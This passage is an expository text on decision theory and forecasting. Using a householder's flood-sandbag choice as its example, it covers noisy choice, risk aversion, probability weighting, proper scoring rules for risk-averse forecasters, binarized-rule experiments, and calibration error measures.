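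The householder loses most when predictions cluster just inside the threshold she uses, rather than near the true one. Dominitz and Manski show that a wrong threshold does most harm when the true probabilities lie at that threshold. The regret is then the distance between the two thresholds times the stakes. With a bonus of 10, she loses 9.9 by acting at 0.101 but only 0.1 by acting at 0.199. She never loses more per decision than the amount of the bonus, because she takes the worse action only if the bonus makes up for the loss.

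Clustered thresholds cause a similar problem for anyone who wants a good score to guarantee good decisions. If users' thresholds are evenly spread, their average regret from a prediction that is off by h is ½h², which equals the expected loss in half the Brier score. A single user's regret can be much larger. For a user with a threshold of 0.2 and stakes of 1, a prediction of 0.19 when the true probability is 0.21 leads to a regret of 0.01, which is 50 times the expected loss in half the Brier score. If the prediction is 0.199 and the true probability is 0.201, her regret is 500 times the expected loss.

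*Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) proves that if a fixed share of users have exactly the same threshold, and the score's weights near it are bounded, no constant multiple of the score's loss can limit the users' regret. A weaker limit based on the square root of that loss still holds. In the first case, it guarantees a regret of at most 0.02.

### Noisy choice

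So far the householder has always chosen the action with the higher expected utility in the table she uses. A real person given the same choice twice may choose differently the second time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the study of such choices to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or sounds was more intense. The answers depended on the difference in intensity, but were somewhat random when the difference was small.

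The simplest rule from that work, due to Luce, makes the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total expected payoff. The rule needs positive payoffs, so we again add 100 to every payoff in the flood table. The householder then acts with probability 0.57 at a prediction of 0.4. If we add 1,000 instead, the probability falls to 0.505. This is a serious drawback, because adding a constant to every payoff shouldn't affect her choice.

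The logistic rule avoids this by using only the difference in expected utility between the two actions, which is D(p − t):

probability of acting = 1/(1 + e^(−λD(p − t))).

The number λ is the precision. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always maximising expected utility. When the two options have equal expected utility, she chooses each with probability one half, whatever the value of λ. She makes a mistake less often the more expected utility it would lose. Economists call this way of choosing a quantal response. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) builds a theory of games in which players respond this way and expect one another to do so.

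Here is how often the householder puts out sandbags if λ is 0.1 per pound:

| Prediction | True payoffs | All payoffs × 5 | Bonus of 10 | Misses count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Multiplying all the payoffs by 5 would not affect an exact maximiser, but it would make the noisy householder much more consistent, just as multiplying λ by 5 would. Restating the payoffs in pence would change nothing, because a precision of 0.1 per pound is the same as 0.001 per penny.

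With λ = 0.1 and evenly spread predictions, noise costs the householder an average of 1.26 a day. The shopkeeper has a hundred times as much at stake but would lose less than 2p a day at the same precision, because noise would affect his choice only when his two options differed by no more than a few tens of pounds.

The evidence for this strong prediction is mixed. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested it in games with two players and two actions each, and found little support for the predicted effect of scale. Goeree and colleagues cite supporting evidence from experiments on the centipede game, in which two players take turns to seize a growing pot or pass it on. Standard theory predicts that the first player will seize it immediately, but in the usual experiments fewer than one in ten do. When the pot could reach thousands of dollars,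 people seized it more often, though still less often than the theory predicts.

Precision may also adjust to the stakes. In the model of *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023), multiplying everyone's payoffs by a constant changes the precision but leaves the final pattern of choices unchanged. An estimate of λ made at one level of stakes may therefore not hold at another.

Noise can reduce the maximum regret caused by a shifted threshold. With a bonus of 10, an exact maximiser can lose up to 10 on a single prediction. A noisy householder with the same bonus and λ = 0.1 never has an expected regret above about 5.7, because she sometimes takes the right action by accident. Dominitz and Manski found something similar in simulations where a clinician estimates probabilities from a sample of 40. When the threshold was wrong, the maximum regret was sometimes lower than it would have been with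 unlimited data, because sampling error occasionally moved an estimate to the side of the threshold that led to the right decision.

If predictions are evenly spread, the bonus slightly reduces the noisy householder's average loss, from 1.26 to 1.18. Most predictions are then above 0.2, where her mistakes are misses, and the bonus prevents enough misses to outweigh the extra false alarms. An exact maximiser would lose 0.50 from the same bonus.

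### Telling a shift from a blur

Shifting the threshold changes the prediction at which the householder is equally likely to act or not. Noise alone leaves that point at 0.2 and makes the change from not acting to acting more gradual. We can't tell the two apart from her choices at a single prediction. If she puts out sandbags half the time when the prediction is 0.1, she may be responding to a bonus of 10 or tossing a coin.

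If the logistic rule is right, repeated choices at two or more predictions are enough to find her threshold, because the logarithm of her odds of acting is a straight line in p, λD(p − t). Suppose she acts 27% of the time at 0.1 and 88% of the time at 0.4. The logarithms are about −1 and 2, and the line crosses zero at 0.2, so her threshold is correct and she is only noisy. If she acts 50% and 95% of the time instead, the logarithms are about 0 and 3 and the line crosses zero at 0.1, so her threshold is too low. The slope is 10 in both cases, but it gives only the product of precision and stakes, so we can't tell from it whether she is choosing carefully about a small sum or carelessly about a large one.

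Changing the stakes would help explain a shift in the threshold. If we multiply all the true payoffs by 5, a householder who gives misses three times their true weight keeps a threshold of 0.077. For a householder who gets a fixed bonus of 10, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.18, because the bonus is now small compared with the other payoffs.

The choices also have to come from the same person. If a thousand householders have exact thresholds that differ, the share who put out sandbags rises gradually with the prediction, just as it would if they were all noisy. People also differ in how noisy they are. *Homogeneity Bias* argues that a realistic population should contain agents who vary in how likely they are to choose badly, and the study of payoff magnitude fitted its data significantly better once it allowed for differences between players. If half the householders toss coins and the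 other half act only when the prediction is above 0.2, 25% act at any prediction below 0.2 and 75% at any above it, which no single logistic curve can match.

Random mistakes can also look like a shift in the threshold if more of the predictions fall on one side of it than the other. Suppose we show the householder ten predictions, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and infer her threshold from how many she acts on. Without mistakes she acts on eight. If she picks the wrong action one time in ten, she acts on 7.4 on average, because she has eight chances to leave the sandbags in the shed by mistake and only two to put them out by mistake. Her threshold then appears to be 0.26. If the ten predictions instead run from 0.05 to 0.23 in steps of 0.02, most of her chances for error are in putting the sandbags out, and the same error rate makes her threshold appear to be below 0.19.

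Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, showed that this can mislead researchers in practice. Earlier experiments had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk averse, meaning they more often chose the safer of two lotteries. Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of Danes two lists of lottery choices, one in which random mistakes would look like caution and one in which they would look like risk-taking. People with lower ability appeared more risk averse on the first list and less risk averse on the second. When the researchers fitted a model in which the amount of noise could vary with ability, the relation between ability and risk aversion disappeared. They recommend using both a balanced set of lists and a model that estimates the noise.

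All these methods make assumptions about the noise. The logistic curve passes through one half at the threshold because the rule makes errors equally likely in both directions. Suppose instead that the householder's mood adds 20 to the appeal of sandbags on 60% of evenings and subtracts 30 on the rest. Her mood averages zero, but at a prediction of 0.1, where sandbags are worse by 10, she puts them out 60% of the time. We would wrongly infer that her threshold was below 0.1. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response can fit any behaviour when errors are this unrestricted. Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly everyone assumes independent errors with the same distribution for each action, and that the theory then makes testable predictions.

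This defends the theory well as a way to predict behaviour, but less well as a way to infer what someone wants. *Time will tell* (2018) points to a data set that favoured alternatives to expected utility when the analysts assumed all choices were equally noisy, but gave no reason to abandon expected utility once they let the noise vary. It proposes using response times as further evidence, since people tend to take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. If noise is symmetric, these times can reveal preferences even between options the person has never had to choose between.

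We can also ask the householder directly for the probability at which she would start putting out sandbags, and compare her answer with her choices. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, study comparisons of this kind for lotteries. If both measurements are noisy, choices and stated values can disagree even when preferences are stable, though researchers have often concluded from such mismatches that people have no stable preferences, or that one of the methods is biased. For one person, stable preferences imply only that if she chooses an option more than half the time, her stated values will also favour it more than half the time.

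O'Donoghue and colleagues examined two collections of experiments, one of 323 and one of 424, and found that 80–90% of the results were compatible with stable preferences. The second collection had choices and stated values from the same people, which allowed a stricter test. In that test, the researchers assumed that noise and preferences were normally distributed, and they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices looked more cautious than stated values in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest. The researchers acknowledge that a rejection could also mean their assumptions about noise were wrong, so even data on both choices and stated values may not settle whether a threshold has moved.

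## Risk aversion and misjudged probabilities

So far we have treated the householder's payoffs in pounds as her utilities. But most people would miss 80 pounds more if they had 100 than if they had 10,000. Someone who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff is risk averse, and we can represent her preferences with a utility function that gets flatter as her wealth grows.

Suppose the householder has 120 pounds in all, and her utility is the natural logarithm of what she has left. With sandbags she has 100 whatever happens. Without them she has 20 after a flood and 120 after a dry day. So

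F = ln 120 − ln 100 = 0.18,

M = ln 100 − ln 20 = 1.61,

and her threshold is 0.18/1.79, or about 0.10 instead of 0.20.

Now someone offers her a ticket that costs £20 and pays £100 if a certain horse wins. She again stands to lose £20 by buying if the horse loses and £80 by not buying if it wins, so a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average amount of money, would buy the ticket if the probability of a win were above 0.2. With logarithmic utility, F is still 0.18, but M is now ln 200 − ln 120 = 0.51, so she buys only if the probability is above 0.26.

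A miss costs her 80 pounds in both cases. Without sandbags, those are the pounds between 20 and 100, which she badly needs. Without the ticket, they are the pounds between 120 and 200, which matter less to her. Sandbags remove a risk and the ticket adds one, so risk aversion lowers one threshold and raises the other. Both effects fade as she gets richer:

| Wealth | Puts out sandbags above | Buys the ticket above |
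|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

None of these thresholds is a mistake if her utility is logarithmic. At a predicted probability of 0.15, she pays 20 to avoid an average loss of 15, as people do when they buy insurance.

Curved utility also makes some amounts matter that a risk-neutral person could ignore. With linear utility, a garden that a flood would ruin anyway had no effect on the threshold. Suppose her wealth is 620 pounds, including a garden worth 500. With logarithmic utility, her threshold is 0.19 if the garden is safe but 0.02 if a flood would destroy it, because the flood would leave her poor when the 80 pounds were at stake. Adding the same amount of money to both entries of a column therefore changes the threshold, although adding the same *utility* still does not.

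### Weighted probabilities

The householder may also have the right payoffs and misjudge the probability. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, a person replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p). Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the standard function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

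If γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. A lower γ overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Nizri and colleagues use γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. With this value, a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.17, and 0.9 gets 0.79.

In a simple version, the householder gives the flood a weight of w(p) and a dry day a weight of 1 − w(p), and counts her payoffs in pounds. She puts out sandbags when w(p) exceeds her threshold. When sandbags cost 20, the correct threshold is 0.2, but w(p) reaches 0.2 at p = 0.135, so she wrongly puts them out when p is between 0.135 and 0.2. When they cost 80, the correct threshold is 0.8, but w(p) doesn't reach 0.8 until p = 0.91, so she wrongly leaves them in when p is between 0.8 and 0.91. The same distortion therefore makes her protect herself too often when protection is cheap and too rarely when it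 is expensive. Her regret is at most 6.5 in the first case and 10.9 in the second.

The full theory has more parts. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and γ differs between gains and losses.

### A distorted belief or a different utility?

Let g be any continuous, strictly increasing function from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. An agent with threshold t who replaces p with g(p) acts when

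g(p) > t.

Since g is increasing, this holds exactly when

p > g⁻¹(t),

where g⁻¹(t) is the probability that g turns into t. So g⁻¹(t) is the agent's effective threshold. Another agent, who takes predictions at face value but has a utility table with the threshold g⁻¹(t), makes the same choice at every prediction. If we observe only one decision, however many times, we can't tell a distorted belief from a distorted utility.

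The argument holds only if g is increasing. Nizri and colleagues note that the weighting function is sure to be increasing only if γ is above 0.279. If g falls anywhere, the agent may act on some predicted probabilities, not act on some higher ones, and act again on still higher ones.

We can learn more by changing the decision. Here are the effective thresholds of four householders, three of whom look the same when sandbags cost 20:

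| Householder | Sandbags at 20 | Sandbags at 80 | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted and risk neutral | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weights probabilities, γ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth 120 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Gets a bonus of 10 for using sandbags | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

This test can't detect some distortions. Whatever sandbags cost, a householder who triples the odds of every flood makes the same choices as one who judges the odds correctly but gives three times as much weight to floods she fails to prepare for. To tell them apart, we would have to ask each householder how likely she thinks a flood is, and her answer may depend on how we pay her for it.

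### Risk-averse forecasters

The quadratic rule, which is the Brier score turned into money, pays a forecaster who reports probability r 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) pounds if the event happens and 100 × (1 − r²) pounds if it doesn't. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) considers a forecaster who believes the event has probability 0.75. If she reports 0.75, she gets £93.75 if the event happens and £43.75 if it doesn't, which averages £81.25 by her own beliefs. If she reports 0.5, she gets £75 either way, and she prefers this if she is sufficiently risk-averse.

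Her best report usually lies between those two. Setting the derivative of her expected utility to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (value of an extra pound if the event happens)/(value of an extra pound if it doesn't).

A risk-averse agent values an extra pound more after the outcome that pays her less, which is the one she thinks less likely. She therefore overstates the chance of that outcome, which moves her reported probability towards one half.

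If the forecaster has the exponential utility function that Liu and Saona use, −e^(−θz), where z is money and θ measures risk aversion, her wealth doesn't affect her choices. At θ = 0.01 per pound, she values an even chance of 100 pounds at 38 pounds. If she believes the probability is 0.2, she reports 0.28, and if she believes it is 0.4, she reports 0.43. A householder who treats her reports as her true probabilities puts out sandbags whenever her true probability is above 0.12.

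The pull isn't always towards one half. Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, work out what risk-averse people report under any continuous, strictly proper rule. With exponential utility, the report r minimises

G(r) + R(r, p)/θ,

where G is the convex curve that gives an honest forecaster's expected payment and R is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the report is from the belief. The report is thus a compromise between the belief and the lowest point of the curve. At that point the tangent is flat, so the payment is the same whatever happens. For the quadratic rule the lowest point is at 0.5, but for the rule that Elliott and colleagues built to favour low thresholds it is at 0.37. Risk-averse forecasters paid by that rule would crowd around 0.37.

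The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to pay less. Dividing all payments by ten has the same effect on the report as dividing θ by ten. If our forecaster can earn at most 10 pounds instead of 100, she reports a belief of 0.2 as 0.21. Chambers and colleagues prove that if we know an upper limit on people's risk aversion, we can find a rule that keeps every misreport as small as we like. But small payments give a forecaster little reason to think hard.

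Smooth risk aversion of this kind doesn't explain everything people do. In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley (2016) note that people with moderate beliefs often report exactly one half, and show that loss aversion can explain both this and the general pull towards the middle. Suppose a forecaster takes the sure 75 as her reference point and counts any shortfall from it double. If her belief is below one half, her best report has twice the odds of her belief, capped at a probability of one half. She reports 0.2 as 0.33, and any belief between 1/3 and 2/3 as exactly 0.5.

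### Forecasters with a stake in the event

Suppose the forecaster lives by the river herself and will lose 100 in a flood. An extra pound is then worth more to her after a flood, so she has a reason to overstate its probability. If the flood comes, the higher payment for her forecast covers part of the damage. With the quadratic rule and θ = 0.01, she reports:

| True belief | No stake in the flood | Loses 100 in a flood |
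|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Under this rule, risk aversion never pushes a report past one half when the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. Hedging a stake can, as in the third row, where a reader would take her report of 0.60 to mean that she expects a flood.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, cite a proof by Karni and Safra (1995) that no scoring rule can elicit someone's probability for an event she has a stake in unless we know her utility function completely. They think the problem may not be critical in a laboratory, where few people care about the colour of a ball. It is more likely to matter for flood forecasters, investors and doctors, who usually care about the events they predict.

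The three repairs below all assume that the forecaster has no such stake, or that we know exactly what it is.

### Transforming the payments

If we know the forecaster's utility function, we can choose a proper score and pay her the amount of money whose utility equals that score. Her expected utility then equals her expected score, so she can't do better than to report her true probabilities. Liu and Saona credit Fang and colleagues (2010) with this observation.

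With exponential utility and a quadratic score h between 0 and 1, the payment in pounds is

−(1/θ) × ln(1 − h + h × e^(−100θ)).

This payment is the sure amount the forecaster would accept in place of a lottery that pays 100 with probability h. At θ = 0.01, a report of 0.4 earns 52 after a flood and 76 after a dry day, instead of the 64 and 84 that the plain quadratic rule pays. A report of 0.5 earns 64 either way. If she believes 0.4 and reports it, no other report is better for her.

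But the repair works only if our value of θ is correct. A risk-neutral forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 would maximise her average payment under this rule by reporting 0.29.

Liu and Saona describe every rule that is proper for a given θ. A rule is proper exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs), where s is the original payment, come from the tangents to a positive concave curve, just as ordinary proper scores come from the tangents to a convex one. The curve is concave because the agent wants e^(−θs) to be small.

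They then find that almost no rules are proper for every θ at once. An extremely risk-averse agent considers only the smaller of the two amounts that a report could earn. For honesty to be best at every belief, this smaller amount must be the same for all reports strictly between 0 and 1. Two reports that earn it after the same outcome must also earn the same amount after the other outcome, or no agent would choose the one that pays less. That leaves at most two pairs of payments, and these must be symmetric for the switch between them to come at one half for every θ. Apart from rules that ignore the report, and some freedom at reports of exactly 0 and 1, the only possible rule pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome that the agent called more likely happens, and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't.

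Like the zero-one score, this rule reveals only whether the belief is above or below one half, which is too little for the householder.

We might want to pay an agent for research as well as honesty. In the other half of the paper, Liu and Saona assume that the agent can buy a signal about the event, that all payments must lie between fixed limits, and that the principal doesn't know what the signal costs. They look for the rule under which the agent would pay the most for the signal. An optimal rule again has only two pairs of payments, but it switches between them at the prior, the probability both parties assign to the event before any research.

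Suppose floods have a prior probability of 0.2, the limits are 0 and 100 pounds, and θ = 0.01. For a report below 0.2, an optimal rule pays 100 after a dry day and nothing after a flood. For a report above 0.2, it pays 100 after a flood and 64 after a dry day. The forecaster reveals only whether her belief is above or below 0.2. This happens to be what the householder needs, but the rule is designed to give the strongest reward for research, not to produce the most informative report. With a prior of 0.05, the same method would reveal only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 0.05, which is of little use to the householder.

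A little risk aversion can make an agent more willing to do research. In one example, the prior is one half, a signal moves it to 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent earns 100 pounds for naming the right outcome. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 25 pounds for the signal. An agent with risk aversion θ = 0.007 would pay up to 26.3 pounds, because the signal also makes her payment less uncertain. As θ grows without limit, the amount falls towards zero, because she could still name the wrong outcome and earn nothing.

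### Paying in chances of a prize

If we don't know the forecaster's utility function, we can reward her with a lottery ticket, as in Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule. She reports a probability r, and we draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. She wins a fixed prize if her squared error is below that number. Her squared error is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² in the first case and 1 − r² in the second.

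There are only two possible payoffs, the prize and no prize. Her expected utility is

u(no prize) + (chance of winning) × (u(prize) − u(no prize)),

so as long as she prefers the prize, she wants the highest overall chance of winning it. The shape of u between the two payoffs makes no difference. Her chance of winning is highest when she reports her true probability, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The idea of paying people in lottery chances goes back at least to Roth and Malouf in 1979.

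Hossain and Okui show that the rule can still lead an agent to report her actual probability, p, when she weights probabilities. If she weights her overall chance of winning by an increasing function, and losing gives her zero or negative utility, she still wants that chance to be as high as possible. This assumes that she combines the chance of the event with the chance in the draw before weighting. If she weights the chance of the event first, as our householder did, she reports w(p) instead of p.

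The rule doesn't remove the incentive to hedge. The forecaster by the river values the prize more after a flood, so with θ = 0.01 she reports a belief of 0.2 as 0.40.

### Correcting the reports afterwards

We can also keep the quadratic rule and correct for the distortion. *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) proposes a correction for risk attitudes and probability weighting. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extends proper scoring rules to people who don't maximise expected value.

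As Hossain and Okui describe the 2009 method, the experimenter first records what each person reports for many events with known probabilities. This gives her personal report function. The experimenter then asks about the event of interest and uses the function to infer her belief from her report. Someone who reported 0.28 when she knew the probability was 0.2 probably believes the probability is 0.2 when she reports 0.28 again.

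The correction requires only that she distort her reports in the same way both times, whatever the reason. Hossain and Okui doubt that we can count on this, since people's utilities and probability weights may depend on the context. The questions also take time. And if she reports everything between 1/3 and 2/3 as one half, we can't correct her report to find out which of those beliefs she holds. In 2011, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker proposed avoiding this problem by adding a fixed sum to one of the two payments. A proper rule stays proper after this change, and if the sum is large enough, every report's payment depends on the outcome, so people no longer have a safe report to choose.

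### Experiments with the binarized rule

Hossain and Okui tested their binarized rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw how many of the 100 balls in an urn had each of three colours, and reported the probability of an event such as drawing a red one. After ten practice rounds, the students played one paid round under the binarized rule and one under the quadratic rule. The experimenters knew the true probability, so they could measure how far each report was from it.

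The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic rule. Hossain and Okui overstate the improvement as 8 points because they take the square root of the difference between the two average squared errors. In their fitted lines, a true probability of 20% corresponds to an average report of about 25% under the quadratic rule and 21% under the binarized rule. At a true probability of 80%, the average report is near 76% under both rules.

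Students who were more risk averse in a separate test reported probabilities closer to 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one, as the theory predicts. In an earlier experiment, however, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) found that people paid in lottery chances behaved even less like risk-neutral agents than people paid in money.

The most serious criticism came from Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would pick a red urn, for example two in ten, and then asked how likely it was that the computer had picked it, so the students only had to repeat the number. The students could win $8 under the binarized rule, and all of them read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

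About sixty students took part in each version, with ten rounds each. In one version they also saw their exact chances of winning for every possible report. In another they got a calculator that combined these chances into one number, and in a third they saw no figures at all. Danz and colleagues counted any answer other than the stated probability as false:

| Version | False reports | False reports when the stated chance wasn't 50% | Of all those reports, moved towards 50% |
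|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances shown | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

People were more honest when they didn't know the incentives for honesty. In another version, students learned their chances only from feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

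The students' risk attitudes didn't predict who misreported, as we would expect if the binarized rule had dealt with risk aversion and something else was wrong. Students may have misreported because it barely lowers the chance of winning. Someone who knows the urn has a 0.8 chance of being red wins 84% of the time by reporting 0.8 and 83% of the time by reporting 0.7. The lower report reduces her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. That looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that a red urn is four times as likely. The calculator reduced false reports, so some students were probably making this mistake. Others seemed to want similar chances in both cases. One wrote that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize regardless of the urn.

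Danz and colleagues also removed the question about beliefs and just asked people to choose a pair of winning chances from the list. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance. This suggests that the payments cause the problem, rather than the word "belief".

The bias can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition and asked participants how well they thought they had done. When participants saw no figures, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, and this helped explain why more men chose to compete. When participants saw the exact chances, the difference in confidence disappeared.

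Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in a *Replication Report* and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their result makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it includes no data from new participants.

An obvious approach is to tell people that honesty pays without explaining how the payments are calculated. This worked in Pittsburgh, but the scoring rule can explain only a small part of the result, because people who can't see the payments can't respond to their exact size. They are trusting the experimenter instead. A professional forecaster who earns her living by a scoring rule will learn how it pays, so the details can't be kept from her for long.

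### Adjusting the probabilities that people see

Nizri and colleagues tried to correct for the user's errors instead of the forecaster's. If people treat a displayed probability d as w(d), a system can display the d for which w(d) equals the probability it calculated. By the equivalence above, this would let people with distorted weights act at their correct thresholds. With γ = 0.71, the system should display 0.135 for a probability of 0.2, and 0.91 for 0.8.

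The inverse of w has no simple formula, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation. They report an average error of less than one percentage point, but the errors are larger for high probabilities. The approximation turns 0.8 into 0.94, and it turns probabilities above about 0.91 into numbers slightly greater than 1.

They ran two experiments with American workers recruited online, dividing the participants in each into five equal groups. In one, 150 people saw twenty rain forecasts and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers, rated how likely they would be to approve each loan, and could revise their rating after seeing a predicted chance of repayment. The loan officers could gain or lose up to 10 cents per decision. Four of the groups saw a neural network's raw predictions, its calibrated predictions, or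 one of these with the adjustment. The fifth, a control group, saw adjusted predictions followed by random outcomes.

People's ratings correlated most strongly with the predictions when the predictions were both calibrated and adjusted. The correlation was significantly higher than in every other group, except the group in the loan experiment that saw adjusted but uncalibrated predictions. Calibration alone made almost no difference. People trusted all the systems except the control about equally.

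A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions, though. Someone whose ratings rise steadily with the chance of rain may still cancel at the wrong point, and the rain experiment had no payoffs from which to work out the right one. Nizri and colleagues also used one value of γ for everybody. If the displayed probabilities were adjusted exactly, a householder who doesn't distort probabilities and acts when the displayed number exceeds 0.2 wouldn't put out her sandbags until the true probability reached 0.25.

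## Acting on predictions that are wrong

So far the householder has gone wrong by maximising the wrong utility or by misjudging a correct probability. Now suppose her utility is right but the forecast is wrong. She chooses her best response as if the forecast were correct, so we need to know when that is safe and how much utility she loses when it isn't.

It is safe when the predictions are calibrated, so that floods come on a share p of the days with prediction p. Whatever her utility table, no other rule based on the prediction alone then gives a higher average payoff. To prove this, we sort the days by prediction:

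1. A rule based on the prediction alone treats all days with prediction p alike.
2. Floods come on a share p of those days, so the average payoff of any action on them equals its expected utility at probability p.
3. The best response has the highest expected utility at p. It is therefore the best action for each prediction, and so the best rule overall.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, also prove the converse, that predictions must be calibrated if best responding is the best rule for every utility table. To see why, suppose floods come on a share q of the days with prediction p, and q differs from p. Anyone with a threshold between p and q would do better over those days by switching to the other action.

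The words "based on the prediction alone" matter because a householder who also uses other information can do better, even when the forecast is calibrated. Suppose the forecast is 0.15 on a group of days, half with wet ground and half with dry. Floods come on 25% of the wet-ground days and 5% of the dry-ground days, which is 15% overall, so the forecast is calibrated. But a householder who also looks at the ground can put out sandbags on the wet-ground days and gain 100 × (0.25 − 0.2) = 5 on each, on average.

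### Who loses from a wrong prediction

Now suppose the forecast is 0.15 on days when floods come 30% of the time. The householder leaves the sandbags in the shed and loses 30 a day on average. With sandbags she would lose 20, so the error costs her 10 a day. Other users with stakes of 100 fare differently:

| Threshold | Response to 0.15 | Best action at 0.30 | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Act | Act | 0 |
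| 0.16 | Do not act | Act | 14 |
| 0.2 (the householder) | Do not act | Act | 10 |
| 0.29 | Do not act | Act | 1 |
| 0.5 | Do not act | Do not act | 0 |

As with a misreported probability, users lose something only if their thresholds lie between the prediction and the true frequency, so the users with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 would lose nothing even with a million at stake.

A householder with a long record of forecasts and floods can correct the error herself. If floods followed 30% of the forecasts of 0.15, she can treat a forecast of 0.15 as 0.30. Replacing each prediction with the observed frequency of the event after that prediction is called recalibration. She could instead move her threshold, as with reports made under an improper rule.

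### The worst case over utilities

A forecaster who publishes to strangers doesn't know their thresholds. Two measures therefore use the largest loss that any user could suffer by best responding to the uncorrected predictions. Both limit the range of the payoffs, since otherwise scaling up the payoffs could make any loss arbitrarily large.

They differ in what the user could have had instead:

- The *U-calibration error* of Kleinberg and colleagues compares her payoff with what she would get by best responding every day to one constant prediction, the overall frequency of the event.
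- The *calibration decision loss* of Hu and Wu compares it with what she would get from the best remapping of the predictions, which is recalibration.

The measures agree if the forecast never changes. Suppose it is 0.15 every day and floods come on 30% of days. The alternative under either measure is then a forecast of 0.30. Among users whose payoffs, like the householder's, lie between −100 and 0, those with thresholds just above 0.15 lose the most, almost 17.6 a day.

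U-calibration error and calibration decision loss can disagree when the forecast varies. In an example from Hu and Wu, adapted to floods, the forecast is 0.25 on half the days, when it never floods, and 0.75 on the other half, when it always does. The householder puts out sandbags every day and loses 20. She would also lose 20 with a constant forecast of 0.5, and no other user does worse than with that constant, so the U-calibration error is zero. But if the forecasts were 0 and 1, she would need sandbags on only half the days and would lose 10, so the calibration decision loss is positive.

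The calibration decision loss is always at least as large as the U-calibration error, and it is zero only if the predictions are calibrated. A U-calibration error of zero means only that no agent would do better by ignoring the predictions and relying on the overall frequency.

Most researchers measure miscalibration by the *expected calibration error*, the average distance between a prediction and the true frequency of the event when that prediction is made. This can exaggerate the harm to users. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecast that is 0.4 when the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 when the true frequency is 0.8. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but the umbrella carrier, whose threshold is 0.5, loses nothing because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency.

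For payoffs between 0 and 1, the calibration decision loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. Gopalan and Hu show with two examples that neither limit can be improved much. Take an expected calibration error of 0.01:

- Suppose the forecast is always 0.50 and it rains on 51% of days. An umbrella carrier who stays without one when indifferent is right on 49% of days instead of 51%, and loses 0.02 a day.
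- Suppose the forecasts are spread almost evenly from 0 to 1 and each is 0.01 too high. Any one threshold then lies between the forecast and the truth on only about 1% of days, and the regret on those days is small. Nobody loses more than about 0.0001 a day.

A forecaster can keep both worst-case measures low without knowing anything about the weather. Suppose an opponent who knows her method decides each day whether it floods. If her method isn't random, the opponent can make it flood whenever she forecasts 0.5 or less and keep it dry whenever she forecasts more, which keeps her expected calibration error at one half or above. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that she can avoid this by choosing her forecasts partly at random, so that the opponent can't know the day's forecast in advance.

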